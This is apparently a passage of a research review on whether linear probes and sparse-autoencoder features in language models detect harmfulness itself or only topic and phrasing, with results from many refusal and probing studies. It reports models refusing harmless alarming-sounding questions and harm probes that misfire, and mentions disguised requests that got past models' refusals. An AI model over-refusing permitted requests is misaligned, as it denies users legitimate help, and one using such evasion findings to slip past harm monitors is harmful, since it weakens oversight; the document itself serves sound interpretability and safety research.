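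The comparison shows that the test was too easy to reveal anything about harm recognition, but it doesn't prove that the probes count words. Two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and Wang and colleagues report the word-count results only for familiar data. Other datasets have the same problem. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, found that word and word-pair frequencies alone detected toxic text and jailbreaks with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98. Their method was less successful at judging sentiment, where counting words misses that "not bad" is praise.

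A more direct approach is to delete the telltale words and test the probe again. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that this took the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models. A probe that had only lost its information would fall to about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one in more than 90% of pairs, so the deletion must have left or created some cue that pointed the wrong way. The result shows that the probes depended heavily on the deleted words, but it is weak evidence about what else the activations contained.

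### From bombs to bread

In their most informative experiment, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to replace the dangerous terms in each prompt with harmless ones while preserving its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". They also asked for replacements that resembled the originals in sound or form, such as "book" for "bomb", so some of the cleaned prompts are presumably rather odd English.

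The probes had learned to separate one harmful set from either Alpaca or Dolly. On the original harmful prompts they were right at least 98.6% of the time. On the cleaned versions, where the right answer is now "harmless", accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%, so the probes still flagged most requests of the bread-making kind. (One passage in the paper describes low accuracy here as a sign that a classifier does understand harm, which would fit only if "harmful" were still the right answer. The discussion of the next experiment makes clear that it isn't.)

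The experiment also rules out the explanation that the probes had learned topic instead of harm. Replacing a bomb with bread changes the topic from weapons to baking and removes the most alarming word, but the probes still flagged the sentence. In these cases, they must have been reacting mainly to the phrasing that remained. A comparison of AdvBench with Alpaca therefore varies at least three things at once: harm, topic and phrasing.

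Adding a third coordinate to the toy model shows how large the effect of phrasing has to be. Put the typical harmless training prompt at (0, 0, 0) and the typical harmful one at (t, h, p), where t, h and p are the differences in topic, harm and phrasing. The difference in means is then (t, h, p). The harmful prompt's score on this direction, before any scaling, is t² + h² + p², and the threshold halfway to it is (t² + h² + p²)/2. A cleaned prompt keeps only the phrasing, so it sits at (0, 0, p) and scores p². The probe flags it when

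p² > t² + h²

In this model, phrasing must outweigh topic and harm combined. With the earlier values of 4 for topic and 1 for harm, p must exceed √17, or about 4.12. A support vector machine weights the coordinates differently, so this threshold doesn't apply to it exactly. Still, most cleaned prompts can't end up on the harmful side unless phrasing, or something else that the cleaning left in, has a large weight.

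To check that phrasing was responsible, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, keeping the harmless meaning and changing the sentence structure. The probes now mostly got them right:

| Model | Harmful set | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
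| Llama-3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The fourth and fifth columns are close to a controlled comparison. The content is harmless and the topic is the same in both, and changing only the wording reverses most of the verdicts. However, an OpenAI model also wrote most of Alpaca, so GPT-4o's rewriting may have moved the prompts closer to the style of the harmless training data as well as further from the style of the harmful data.

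Wang and colleagues do not report testing the probes on the original harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way. If the probes relied on phrasing alone, they should classify a reworded request for a bomb as harmless. If they still flagged it, they would have to be using something about its content too. Without this test, the results show that phrasing was enough to trigger the probes, but not that the probes used only phrasing.

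Vocabulary evidently matters as well. The safe half of XSTest consists of harmless questions that contain alarming words. The same kind of probe wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them, although other researchers' probes flag hardly any. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar weakness in probes that score a conversation token by token, some of which flagged talk about strategy in a game as real harmful intent.

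### The last token of the last layer

Reading only the last token is risky when the prompt sets end differently, as Llorente-Saguer found with AdvBench and Alpaca. Cleaning a prompt word by word would keep its final punctuation, but paraphrasing might well change it. Part of what Wang and colleagues call instructional patterns could therefore simply be the presence of a final full stop or question mark.

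The choice of layer is another possible objection. The last layer prepares the model's next word, and a judgement of harm might be easier to find earlier. Wang and colleagues repeated the test at the first, middle and last layers of three models, training on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval:

| Model | Layer | Accuracy on familiar data | Detection on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | first | 94.2% | 24.0% |
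| Gemma-3 4B | middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| Gemma-3 4B | last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | first | 97.9% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | first | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

So the failure isn't limited to the last layer. At the first layer, the last token's activation has had almost no opportunity to take in information from the rest of the sentence, yet the probes still sorted familiar prompts with 94% to 98% accuracy. The signal they used can't have required much processing.

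However, the test samples only three layers and doesn't vary the token position, which Zhao and colleagues' results suggest matters at least as much as layer. Wang and colleagues did train other classifiers on the same data for Gemma-3 4B, including a more flexible small neural network, but accuracy on cleaned prompts stayed between about 23% and 30%.

They also compared chat models with their base versions. Detection on AdvBench was about equally poor in both, though slightly better in the base model for two of the three families. Safety training evidently did not make these probes more robust.

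### Blaming the training data

As in the toy model, a badly chosen set of training prompts can make a probe fail even when the model's activations contain a usable signal for harm.

Earlier content moderation systems had the same problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues studied a neural network trained to recognise rude or disrespectful comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the network had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

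Dixon and colleagues kept the network's design but added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to its training data. The passages used the names of social groups in harmless contexts. On test sentences built around such names, mean AUROC rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The network had already been able to use context, but too few of its original training examples required it. However, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found that a later version of Google's toxicity classifier, built with these techniques, still had some of the bias.

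If the probes' training data causes the problem in the same way, probes trained on more varied prompts should transfer better. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides a much larger test, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, instructions hidden in emails or documents, and ordinary harmless text. After merging two very similar datasets, Fomin trained a linear probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

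| Model | AUROC, test prompts from familiar datasets | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

These are real losses, but the probes remain far better than guessing. We can roughly compare the results with Wang and colleagues' on Llama-3.1 8B, since both studies probed its final layer. Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the training set, while Fomin's caught 90.8%. Neither study trained its probes on AdvBench. The studies differ in other ways, but the most obvious reason for the improvement is Fomin's broader training data. This suggests that much of Wang and colleagues' result comes from how they trained their probes.

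HarmBench complicates this, because Fomin's probe caught only 42.8% of it when it was held out, even with AdvBench in the training data. Some HarmBench prompts ask for copyrighted text and may resemble nothing else in the collection. The figure rises to 65% when the probe reads the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat markers. AdvBench may have been easy to detect partly because it resembles HarmBench, which was in the training data. When Fomin removed both, the probe still trained on jailbreaks and hidden instructions but had no dedicated set of plain harmful requests, and detection across the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

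"Malicious" in this collection also covers more than harm in the ordinary sense. An attempt to get a chatbot to reveal its password has little in common with a request for poison, except that a developer would want to block both. A probe that fails to transfer between them may still have found a harm signal.

### Shortcuts that don't explain the gap

Fomin had good reason to suspect that the probes were identifying datasets. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations with 89% accuracy, and from SAE features with almost 97%. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising one of those is enough to label the prompt correctly.

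SAE features offer a way to look for the culprits. Let w_j be the weight that the full probe gives to feature j, and w_j^(−i) its weight after retraining without dataset i. Fomin defines the feature's retention as

r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i

A feature that is useful in every dataset keeps its weight whichever one is removed, so its retention is near 1, while a feature that matters only because of one dataset loses most of its weight when that dataset is removed. Fomin classed features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts in Llama-3.1 8B and 22 in Gemma-3 27B.

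Removing these shortcuts did little to improve transfer. In Llama, removing all 14 changed the average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. In Gemma, removing the 22 raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Fomin concludes that other features compensate for the missing ones, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the poor transfer. The shortcuts arise because the probes are fitted to particular datasets, and the probes' dependence on those datasets is spread over more of the activation than a list of suspicious features can capture.

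Another of Fomin's experiments suggests why it is hard to remove. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset worsened detection by 1.75 percentage points on average, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset therefore overlaps with the information that identifies an attack. This is unsurprising, since AdvBench's many requests for help with crimes are among its most distinctive features. The overlap may consist of information about harm, topic or phrasing, and this experiment doesn't show which. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improve transfer somewhat by adding an instruction to classify the input, but they don't claim that the resulting probe detects harmfulness itself.

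### Evidence for topic

Phrasing explains the bread result better than topic does, so the sceptical view needs separate evidence that topic matters. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) provides some. Schwarz fitted difference-in-means probes to AdvBench and Alpaca in five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to 70 harmless requests, each written to share its topic and general form with a harmful one. With thresholds set on the original data, the probes flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless requests, although they usually scored the matching harmful request higher. A system that relied on these probes would probably treat a security analyst who asked for help examining malware much like someone who wanted to spread it.

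Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a milder version of the problem with probes trained on XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts use the same alarming words. In four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, compared with at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Training on XSTest had made the probes less dependent on particular words, but a sensitive subject or an ominous tone could still raise their scores.

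### From probes to models

None of this shows that the models lack a representation of harm. Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. They asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was malicious, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. The models answered correctly for at least 99.8% of harmless prompts from Alpaca and Dolly and for 96.5% to 99.8% of harmful ones from AdvBench and HarmBench.

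The conclusion is plausible, but the test has the same flaw as the ones it is meant to correct. A model could answer almost every question correctly by using topic or vocabulary to tell AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts. The cleaned prompts and XSTest would have made a much better test. The test also measures whether a model can judge harm when asked, and a model that can may not do so every time it answers an ordinary request.

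Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Harmful prompts and their cleaned versions landed close together, while prompts from other datasets formed separate clusters. They take this as a sign that structure shapes the representations more than meaning does. They may be right, but a plot of the largest sources of variation can miss a small one. A harm axis as short as the toy model's could classify every request correctly and still not show up in the plot.

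Stronger evidence against the models has to come from their behaviour. Röttger and colleagues found, for example, that Llama 2 refused many harmless questions containing alarming words, though cues in its safety training may explain this. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models for film recommendations in conversations where the user was a child, and changed "a good movie" to "an explicit movie". The change significantly altered the models' behaviour. Copying early-layer activations between the two versions shifted that behaviour in both directions, which suggests that the models were reacting to the word before they had done much processing of its context.

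The researchers treat the added word as a surface cue that leaves the user's intent unchanged, which is debatable. A child who asks for an explicit film is asking for something different from one who asks for a good film, so a model that becomes more cautious may have understood the request correctly.

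## The view that a judgement of harm is built from topic-specific features

Some requests are harmful only because of facts about their subject. Bleach and ammonia are ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them produces a toxic gas. A model can't recognise that danger without first working out which chemicals the request involves. This suggests a position between the other two. Models might have features for particular dangers, such as poisons, malware and blackmail, which contribute to a more general judgement that a request is harmful, which then leads to refusal. Topic recognition and harm recognition would be separate stages of one computation, with the second depending on the first.

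This view would explain some results that otherwise seem to conflict. Fomin's probes may have lost accuracy on new datasets because they learned features specific to the dangers in their training data, even if the model also had a general signal for harm. Base models could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones because they already have topic-specific features, whether or not they make a general judgement of harm.

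In a minimal version of the idea, the general signal H depends on specific features and a threshold θ:

H = max(0, w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ − θ)

Each d is the activation of one specific feature, and each w is the strength of its connection to H. None of these features has to represent harm. Suppose a feature for bombs and a feature for requests for building instructions each contribute 0.6, and θ is 1. H is then 0 for a history lesson about bombs or a request for help building a shed, and 0.2 for a request for help building a bomb. Suppressing the bomb feature would remove the harm signal for bombs but leave it intact for poisons. Suppressing H would stop refusals on every topic without removing the model's information about what bombs and poisons do.

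### A traced refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a chain of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates the model's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's next word. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I", they traced the graph backwards from that word. They grouped features with similar meanings into clusters by hand, then suppressed whole clusters in the original model to check the graph.

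Their main example asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the combination. In the graph, features for the individual words activate a cluster concerned with the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. That cluster activates one for harmful requests, which activates one for refusal, which produces the "I". The interventions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* mostly bear this out:

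| Cluster suppressed | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Something closer to a public safety announcement |
| The conversation between a human and an assistant | An immediate warning in place of the usual refusal |

The first two rows match the toy model. The later stages mostly fail without the specific knowledge. Without the general judgement, the model no longer refuses, but its knowledge that the mixture is poisonous still affects what it writes. However, the cluster at the start of this chain already concerns a danger, so the example is better evidence that the general judgement comes from specific knowledge of harm than that it comes from neutral topic features.

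Lindsey and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts, and found features for assassination, criminals and blackmail upstream of a general "harmful request" feature. These specific features are mostly active on text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones are mostly active when a person asks an assistant for something inappropriate. They also found very few refusal features when they trained their feature dictionaries on pretraining text alone. They suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects these to a general feature that triggers refusal. The scarcity of refusal features is weak evidence for this, because a dictionary trained on text with few refusals might miss such features even if the model had them.

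A single junction is probably too simple, because several dozen features consistently contributed to refusals across 200 varied harmful prompts, and these features fell into loose groups. The method also has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from the successes. Every graph contains "error nodes", which stand for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. The graphs also treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show how the model selects which earlier words to combine.

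### When the subject is not enough

Another case in the same paper gives the best evidence that the general judgement responds to more than topic. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku directly how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" combine with features for "make" to activate features for making a bomb, and these activate the features for harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in a puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, wrote "BOMB" and began to answer before it refused. When it wrote the word, the features most likely to signal a harmful request were at 30% or less of their level for the direct question.

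Lindsey and colleagues then intervened at that word. Activating a feature for making a bomb also activated the harmful-request features, and could make the model refuse at once. Activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, at any strength they tried. The intervention that caused refusal was artificially strong, at ten times the feature's natural level later in the reply. Still, the contrast fits the idea that the model combines a subject with what the user wants to do about it.

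Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report a case that complicates this account. They gave the same model a prompt that spelled out "bomb" with spaces between the letters. The model refused, but the graph contained no features specific to making bombs, and the features for "bomb" led almost directly to those for harmful requests. Chen and Lindsey therefore predicted that the verb wouldn't matter. When they changed "make" to "detect", the model refused again, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives.

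The bomb feature can't explain this refusal, even though it looks like a refusal based on topic alone. The feature was more active on a plainly worded question about detecting a bomb, and the model answered that question. When Chen and Lindsey traced the graph back from the harmful-request features, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the odd spelling resembles jailbreaks from the model's training, but found no direct evidence for this.

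### Yeo and colleagues' two sets of features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for the same dependence more systematically in two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected features in two steps. In each layer they kept the SAE features whose directions were most similar to the model's refusal direction. They then estimated how much each of these contributed to the first word of a refusal. Measuring this directly would mean rerunning the model for every feature, so they used an approximation:

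effect of feature j ≈ (∂m/∂z_j) × (z′_j − z_j)

Here z_j is the feature's activation on a harmful request, z′_j is its activation on the same request after the refusal direction is removed, and m measures how far the model's first word has shifted from refusing towards complying. The slope ∂m/∂z_j is averaged over several points between the two activations. Both activations come from the same request, so this step holds the topic fixed, unlike the first step, which relies on a refusal direction obtained by contrasting harmful and harmless instructions.

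Yeo and colleagues repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful question, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for all seven categories. They interpret these common features as refusal features and the remaining, category-specific ones as harm features. If harm leads to refusal, suppressing the second kind should weaken the first. For a refusal feature whose activation falls from A to A′, the suppression rate is (A − A′)/A. The results are averages over the seven categories:

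| Model | Suppression of refusal features: category-specific | Random | Fall in probability of "I": category-specific | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

So about half of the refusal features' activity depends on features that vary with the kind of request. The fall in the probability of "I" is weaker evidence, because Yeo and colleagues chose the features for their effect on that word.

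The comparison with random features is also weaker than it looks, even though the random sets were a hundred times larger. Most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, and Yeo and colleagues intervened by multiplying activations, which leaves an inactive feature at zero. A fairer control would use features that are equally active on the same requests but unrelated to refusal. In Llama, suppressing only the category-specific features did little to change whether the model refused, so something else in the model must have been enough to sustain the refusal.

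The names of the two sets are also questionable. A feature that matters for fraud but not for physical harm could just as well represent the topic, and a feature that matters for all seven categories could represent harm in general. The experiment would then show topic features leading to harm features, whereas Yeo and colleagues interpret it as harm features leading to refusal features. One of Llama's common features has the automatically generated label "themes related to violence and the consequences of conflict", which seems to describe harm rather than refusal. But the common features are most active at the template markers after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by refusal, so the common set may well contain both harm and refusal features.

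There may also be intermediate stages. Yeo and colleagues found features for violence, legal terms and consequences that several of the seven categories shared, but not all. They suggest that a model might pass from harm to legality, then to consequences, and then to refusal, though they haven't tested this.

Yeo and colleagues also compared disguised harmful requests that got past the models with plain versions that the models refused. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker on the disguised versions and the category-specific features only 10% weaker, as expected if the model still recognised the subject. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker and the category-specific features 49% weaker. They think this may be because SAE features are sensitive to particular words, and the disguise had removed those words. If so, some of Gemma's "harm" features represent vocabulary more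 than topic or harm.

### The trouble with labels

Several labels can fit the same SAE feature, whether a researcher or a language model chooses them. If a feature's top examples are reports of bombings and arguments about explosives, "harm", "violence" and "explosives" would all describe them well. Yeo and colleagues distrust such labels, so they sort features by their causal effects. But a topic feature could also make the model refuse, so an effect on refusal doesn't settle whether the feature represents topic or harm.

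A label can even obscure whether a feature responds to harmful text or to text that discourages harm. *SAFER* (2025), a study of the reward models that score replies during training, lists a feature named "harmful or unsafe content", but according to its longer description, the texts that activate it emphasise avoiding harm and promoting respect and consent. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a language model to decide from the labels which features are relevant to safety. The criteria include violence, moral reasoning and refusal, so a feature from any stage of the supposed chain would qualify.

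In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues look for refusal features in Alibaba's Qwen3 models without using labels, by recording which features are active during a refusal. Their only example is a refusal to help hack into computer systems. The refusal mentions hacking, so a feature for computer security could easily be among the candidates.

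Telling these possibilities apart takes at least three prompts: a harmful request about bombs, a harmless text about bombs and a harmful request about something else.

| Prompt | Explosives feature | General harm feature | Feature for harmful requests about explosives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for help building a bomb | active | active | active |
| A history lesson about bombs | active | inactive | inactive |
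| The request to poison a flatmate's soup | inactive | active | inactive |

The history lesson alone isn't enough. A feature that is inactive on it might represent harm in general or only harm involving explosives.

Chen and Lindsey have come closest to running this test. Based on the displayed examples, some features in their graphs appeared to be specifically about making bombs, so they wrote more varied prompts by hand. The percentages are relative to the strongest activation among those examples.

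| Feature | Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bomb" | What does "bomb" mean in slang? | 113.5% |
| "Bomb" | Make a meme about a bomb emoji | 111.6% |
| "Bomb" | How to make a bomb | 89.3% |
| "Harmful request" | How do I make a bomb? | 78.8% |
| "Harmful request" | What's in *The Anarchist Cookbook*? | 78.2% |
| "Harmful request" | How do you make a chemical weapon? | 67.6% |

The first feature evidently represents the word or the subject, since it is more active on a question about slang than on a request for instructions. The second could represent either suspicious requests or violent extremism as a subject. It responds to chemical weapons as well as bombs, but it is about as active on a question about the contents of a book known for its bomb recipes as on a request to make a bomb. The published list contains no history lesson and no request about fraud or poisoned soup, either of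 which would have helped to distinguish the two readings. Chen and Lindsey present these results as informal notes and conclude that displayed examples can mislead when they come from too narrow a collection of texts.

Yeo and colleagues report that their refusal features are almost inactive on harmless instructions, but those instructions came from Alpaca, so they were rarely about anything dangerous. They don't report how their category-specific features respond to harmless texts about fraud or violence, a comparison that would show whether the features detect harm or only the topic.

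Some evidence suggests that a feature can push a model towards refusal without representing harm. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* examines three harmless prompts that sound slightly risky, all of which Gemma-2-2B answers. For a prompt about hugging somebody, the early feature with the most influence on the refusal direction represented sexual content, which is a topic, though not quite the topic of the prompt. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which studies features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, warns against reading much into the mere existence of features for dangerous content, and recommends studying when they are active and which circuits they belong to.

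### Order and structure in later studies

If a model builds its judgement of harm from topic features, it should represent topic in earlier layers than harm. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the activation at the last token to sort harmful prompts into ten categories, such as harassment and self-harm. Because every prompt is harmful, the classifier can't succeed by detecting harm in general. It achieved an average AUROC of 0.903 at the model's first layer and did only moderately better at deeper ones. Information about the kind of harm is therefore available from the first layer, though some of it may just reflect vocabulary.

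The general judgement of harm seems to take longer to form. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but when a statement of harmful intent preceded each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. The questions themselves stayed the same, but the statements added harmful wording as well as a harmful purpose. Goel and colleagues found features for detecting harm, which responded to the harmful phrases, and a separate feature for refusing and offering an alternative. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%, while suppressing the harm-detection feature they had identified did not reliably help. They suggest that the model may assemble its assessment of harm across many layers before this reaches the refusal feature, in which case no single harm feature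 would be the junction in the toy model.

Other work also treats harm features as more varied than refusal features. *REINS* (2026), a method for making models refuse more reliably, selects harm features separately for each prompt but uses a fixed set of refusal features. This is a design choice, but it is consistent with Yeo and colleagues' results. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* likewise distinguishes features shared by many kinds of refusal from those specific to one.

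Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a double dissociation between two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. One set of features distinguished harmful requests from ordinary questions, and another distinguished questions about the model itself, such as a request for its hidden instructions. Suppressing the first set reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and didn't affect refusals of questions about the model. Suppressing the second reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35%, but the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. The first set had almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear effect at layer 20, which again suggests that the judgement forms fairly late.

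Khindkar and Povarova think their results point to two refusal circuits instead of one shared mechanism. Even if they are right, questions about hidden instructions aren't harmful in the ordinary sense, so a separate circuit for them wouldn't rule out a single judgement of harm that covers bombs, fraud and poison. The experiment also used only 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind.

They also activated the harm-side features while the model answered 50 harmless questions. It refused eight of them, compared with none in 150 trials with random features. When asked how to learn Spanish, it called this "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". These features came from harmful prompts about drugs and weapons, so if they represented only those topics, the model might have brought up drugs or weapons. It described learning Spanish as dangerous instead, which suggests that some of the features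 are not tied to a subject.

These features may still represent the stock phrases of refusals more than any judgement about danger. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks down a refusal direction, for questions that a model declines to answer, into features and finds that most of them represent the wording of refusals. The only feature that carried the causal effect was one that produces the refusal's opening word.

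## Does the harm signal remain when the topic is held fixed?

On all three views, a model's activations should differ between a request for a password-stealing program and a question about lentil soup. Their predictions differ for matched pairs, such as a request to copy the saved passwords off the user's own old laptop and a request to copy them off a colleague's.

If models compute harm separately from topic, a harmful request should score much higher on a harm direction than a harmless request on the same topic, even if the direction was fitted to requests about other topics, and a single threshold should work for every topic. If apparent harm recognition is mostly a response to wording and topic, the two requests should score about the same, and word counts should be enough to detect any remaining gap. If models build the judgement of harm from topic-specific features, the gap should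 vary in size by topic, and detectors should do worse on topics missing from their training data.

### Same topic, different reason for refusing

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two concern things the model can't do, two concern requests too vague to answer, and the last is over-refusal.

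For each of the 11 kinds, Joad and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations, just before the reply, between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the resulting directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions fitted to fresh samples of the same kind had average cosines of at least 0.95. Steering along any of the 11 directions could still make the models refuse most requests, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the reason they gave. For instance, a direction fitted to requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma explain that it was an AI and couldn't act in the physical world.

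Hate speech and professional advice are different subjects, so these angles could reflect topic. To check, Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every prompt that called for a refusal, without telling it the kind of refusal. They then merged the labels into 18 domains. The largest domain, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 kinds of refusal, and technology and health each appeared in ten. The kinds are therefore not sorted by topic, although a domain that appears in two kinds can still make up a much larger share of one than of the other.

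A second test held the topic fixed more directly. Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite each prompt to keep its subject but invite a different kind of refusal. They then rebuilt the direction from these prompts, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful requests, and counted how many refusals gave the new reason.

| Rewriting | Refusals giving the new reason, without steering | With steering |
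|---|---|---|
| Safety to lack of capability | 6 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Safety to vagueness | 14 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Safety to an unsupported medium | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Vagueness to safety | 26 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Lack of capability to safety | 26 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Unsupported medium to safety | 26 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Only the first row shows a large change. In response to a question about human taxidermy, the unsteered model cited its illegality, while the steered model cited its own inability to do taxidermy. Two of the six rewritings had no effect in the intended direction. Joad and colleagues suggest that a request the model recognises as harmful keeps producing a safety refusal however it is phrased. The last three rows all change in the intended direction, but by only four to seven responses, and chance alone could easily change such a count by about five.

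The baseline is also weaker than it should be because the middle column comes from the unsteered model. The table therefore can't separate the effect of rewriting the prompts from the effect of steering at all. Steering with the direction from the original prompts would be a better baseline. That direction can produce mixed reasons too. In one published example, a direction built from safety requests made Gemma write that it was "not a criminal" but a computer program.

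The 11 kinds of refusal also share many SAE features. For each kind, Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. Chance can't produce an overlap that large, but the method may exaggerate it. Ten of the 11 kinds were compared with the same pool of harmless prompts, and 1,000 features is a long list for a single token position, where relatively few may ever be active. The feature labels are no clearer than those in the previous section. The labelling model described one shared feature as "malware and doxxing requests" or as requests to translate attached media, depending on which prompts it was given.

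These results separate topic from the reason for refusing, which is close to harm recognition but not the same. The model should still decline or question every rewritten prompt, and the activations come from the position where refusal is strongest. To test harm recognition, the comparison must include requests that the model should answer.

### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

Schwarz made that comparison with 450 matched pairs. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one by hand. The harmless request in each pair asks for legitimate work on the same subject as the harmful one, such as research, content moderation or authorised security work. The earlier discussion of this study covered thresholds, which blocked most of the harmless requests, but the probes' ranking of the requests is better evidence of what the activations contain.

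The table gives AUROCs for the main set of 70 pairs. All the detectors were trained on the same 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and the last two did not use a language model's activations.

| Detector | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest's safe questions | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 |
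| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 0.976 | 0.535 | 41 of 70 |
| Counts of short character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 | 49 of 70 |

Matching the topics removes much of the signal but not all of it. AUROC understates the loss, because it is compressed near 1. If harmful and harmless scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is

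d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

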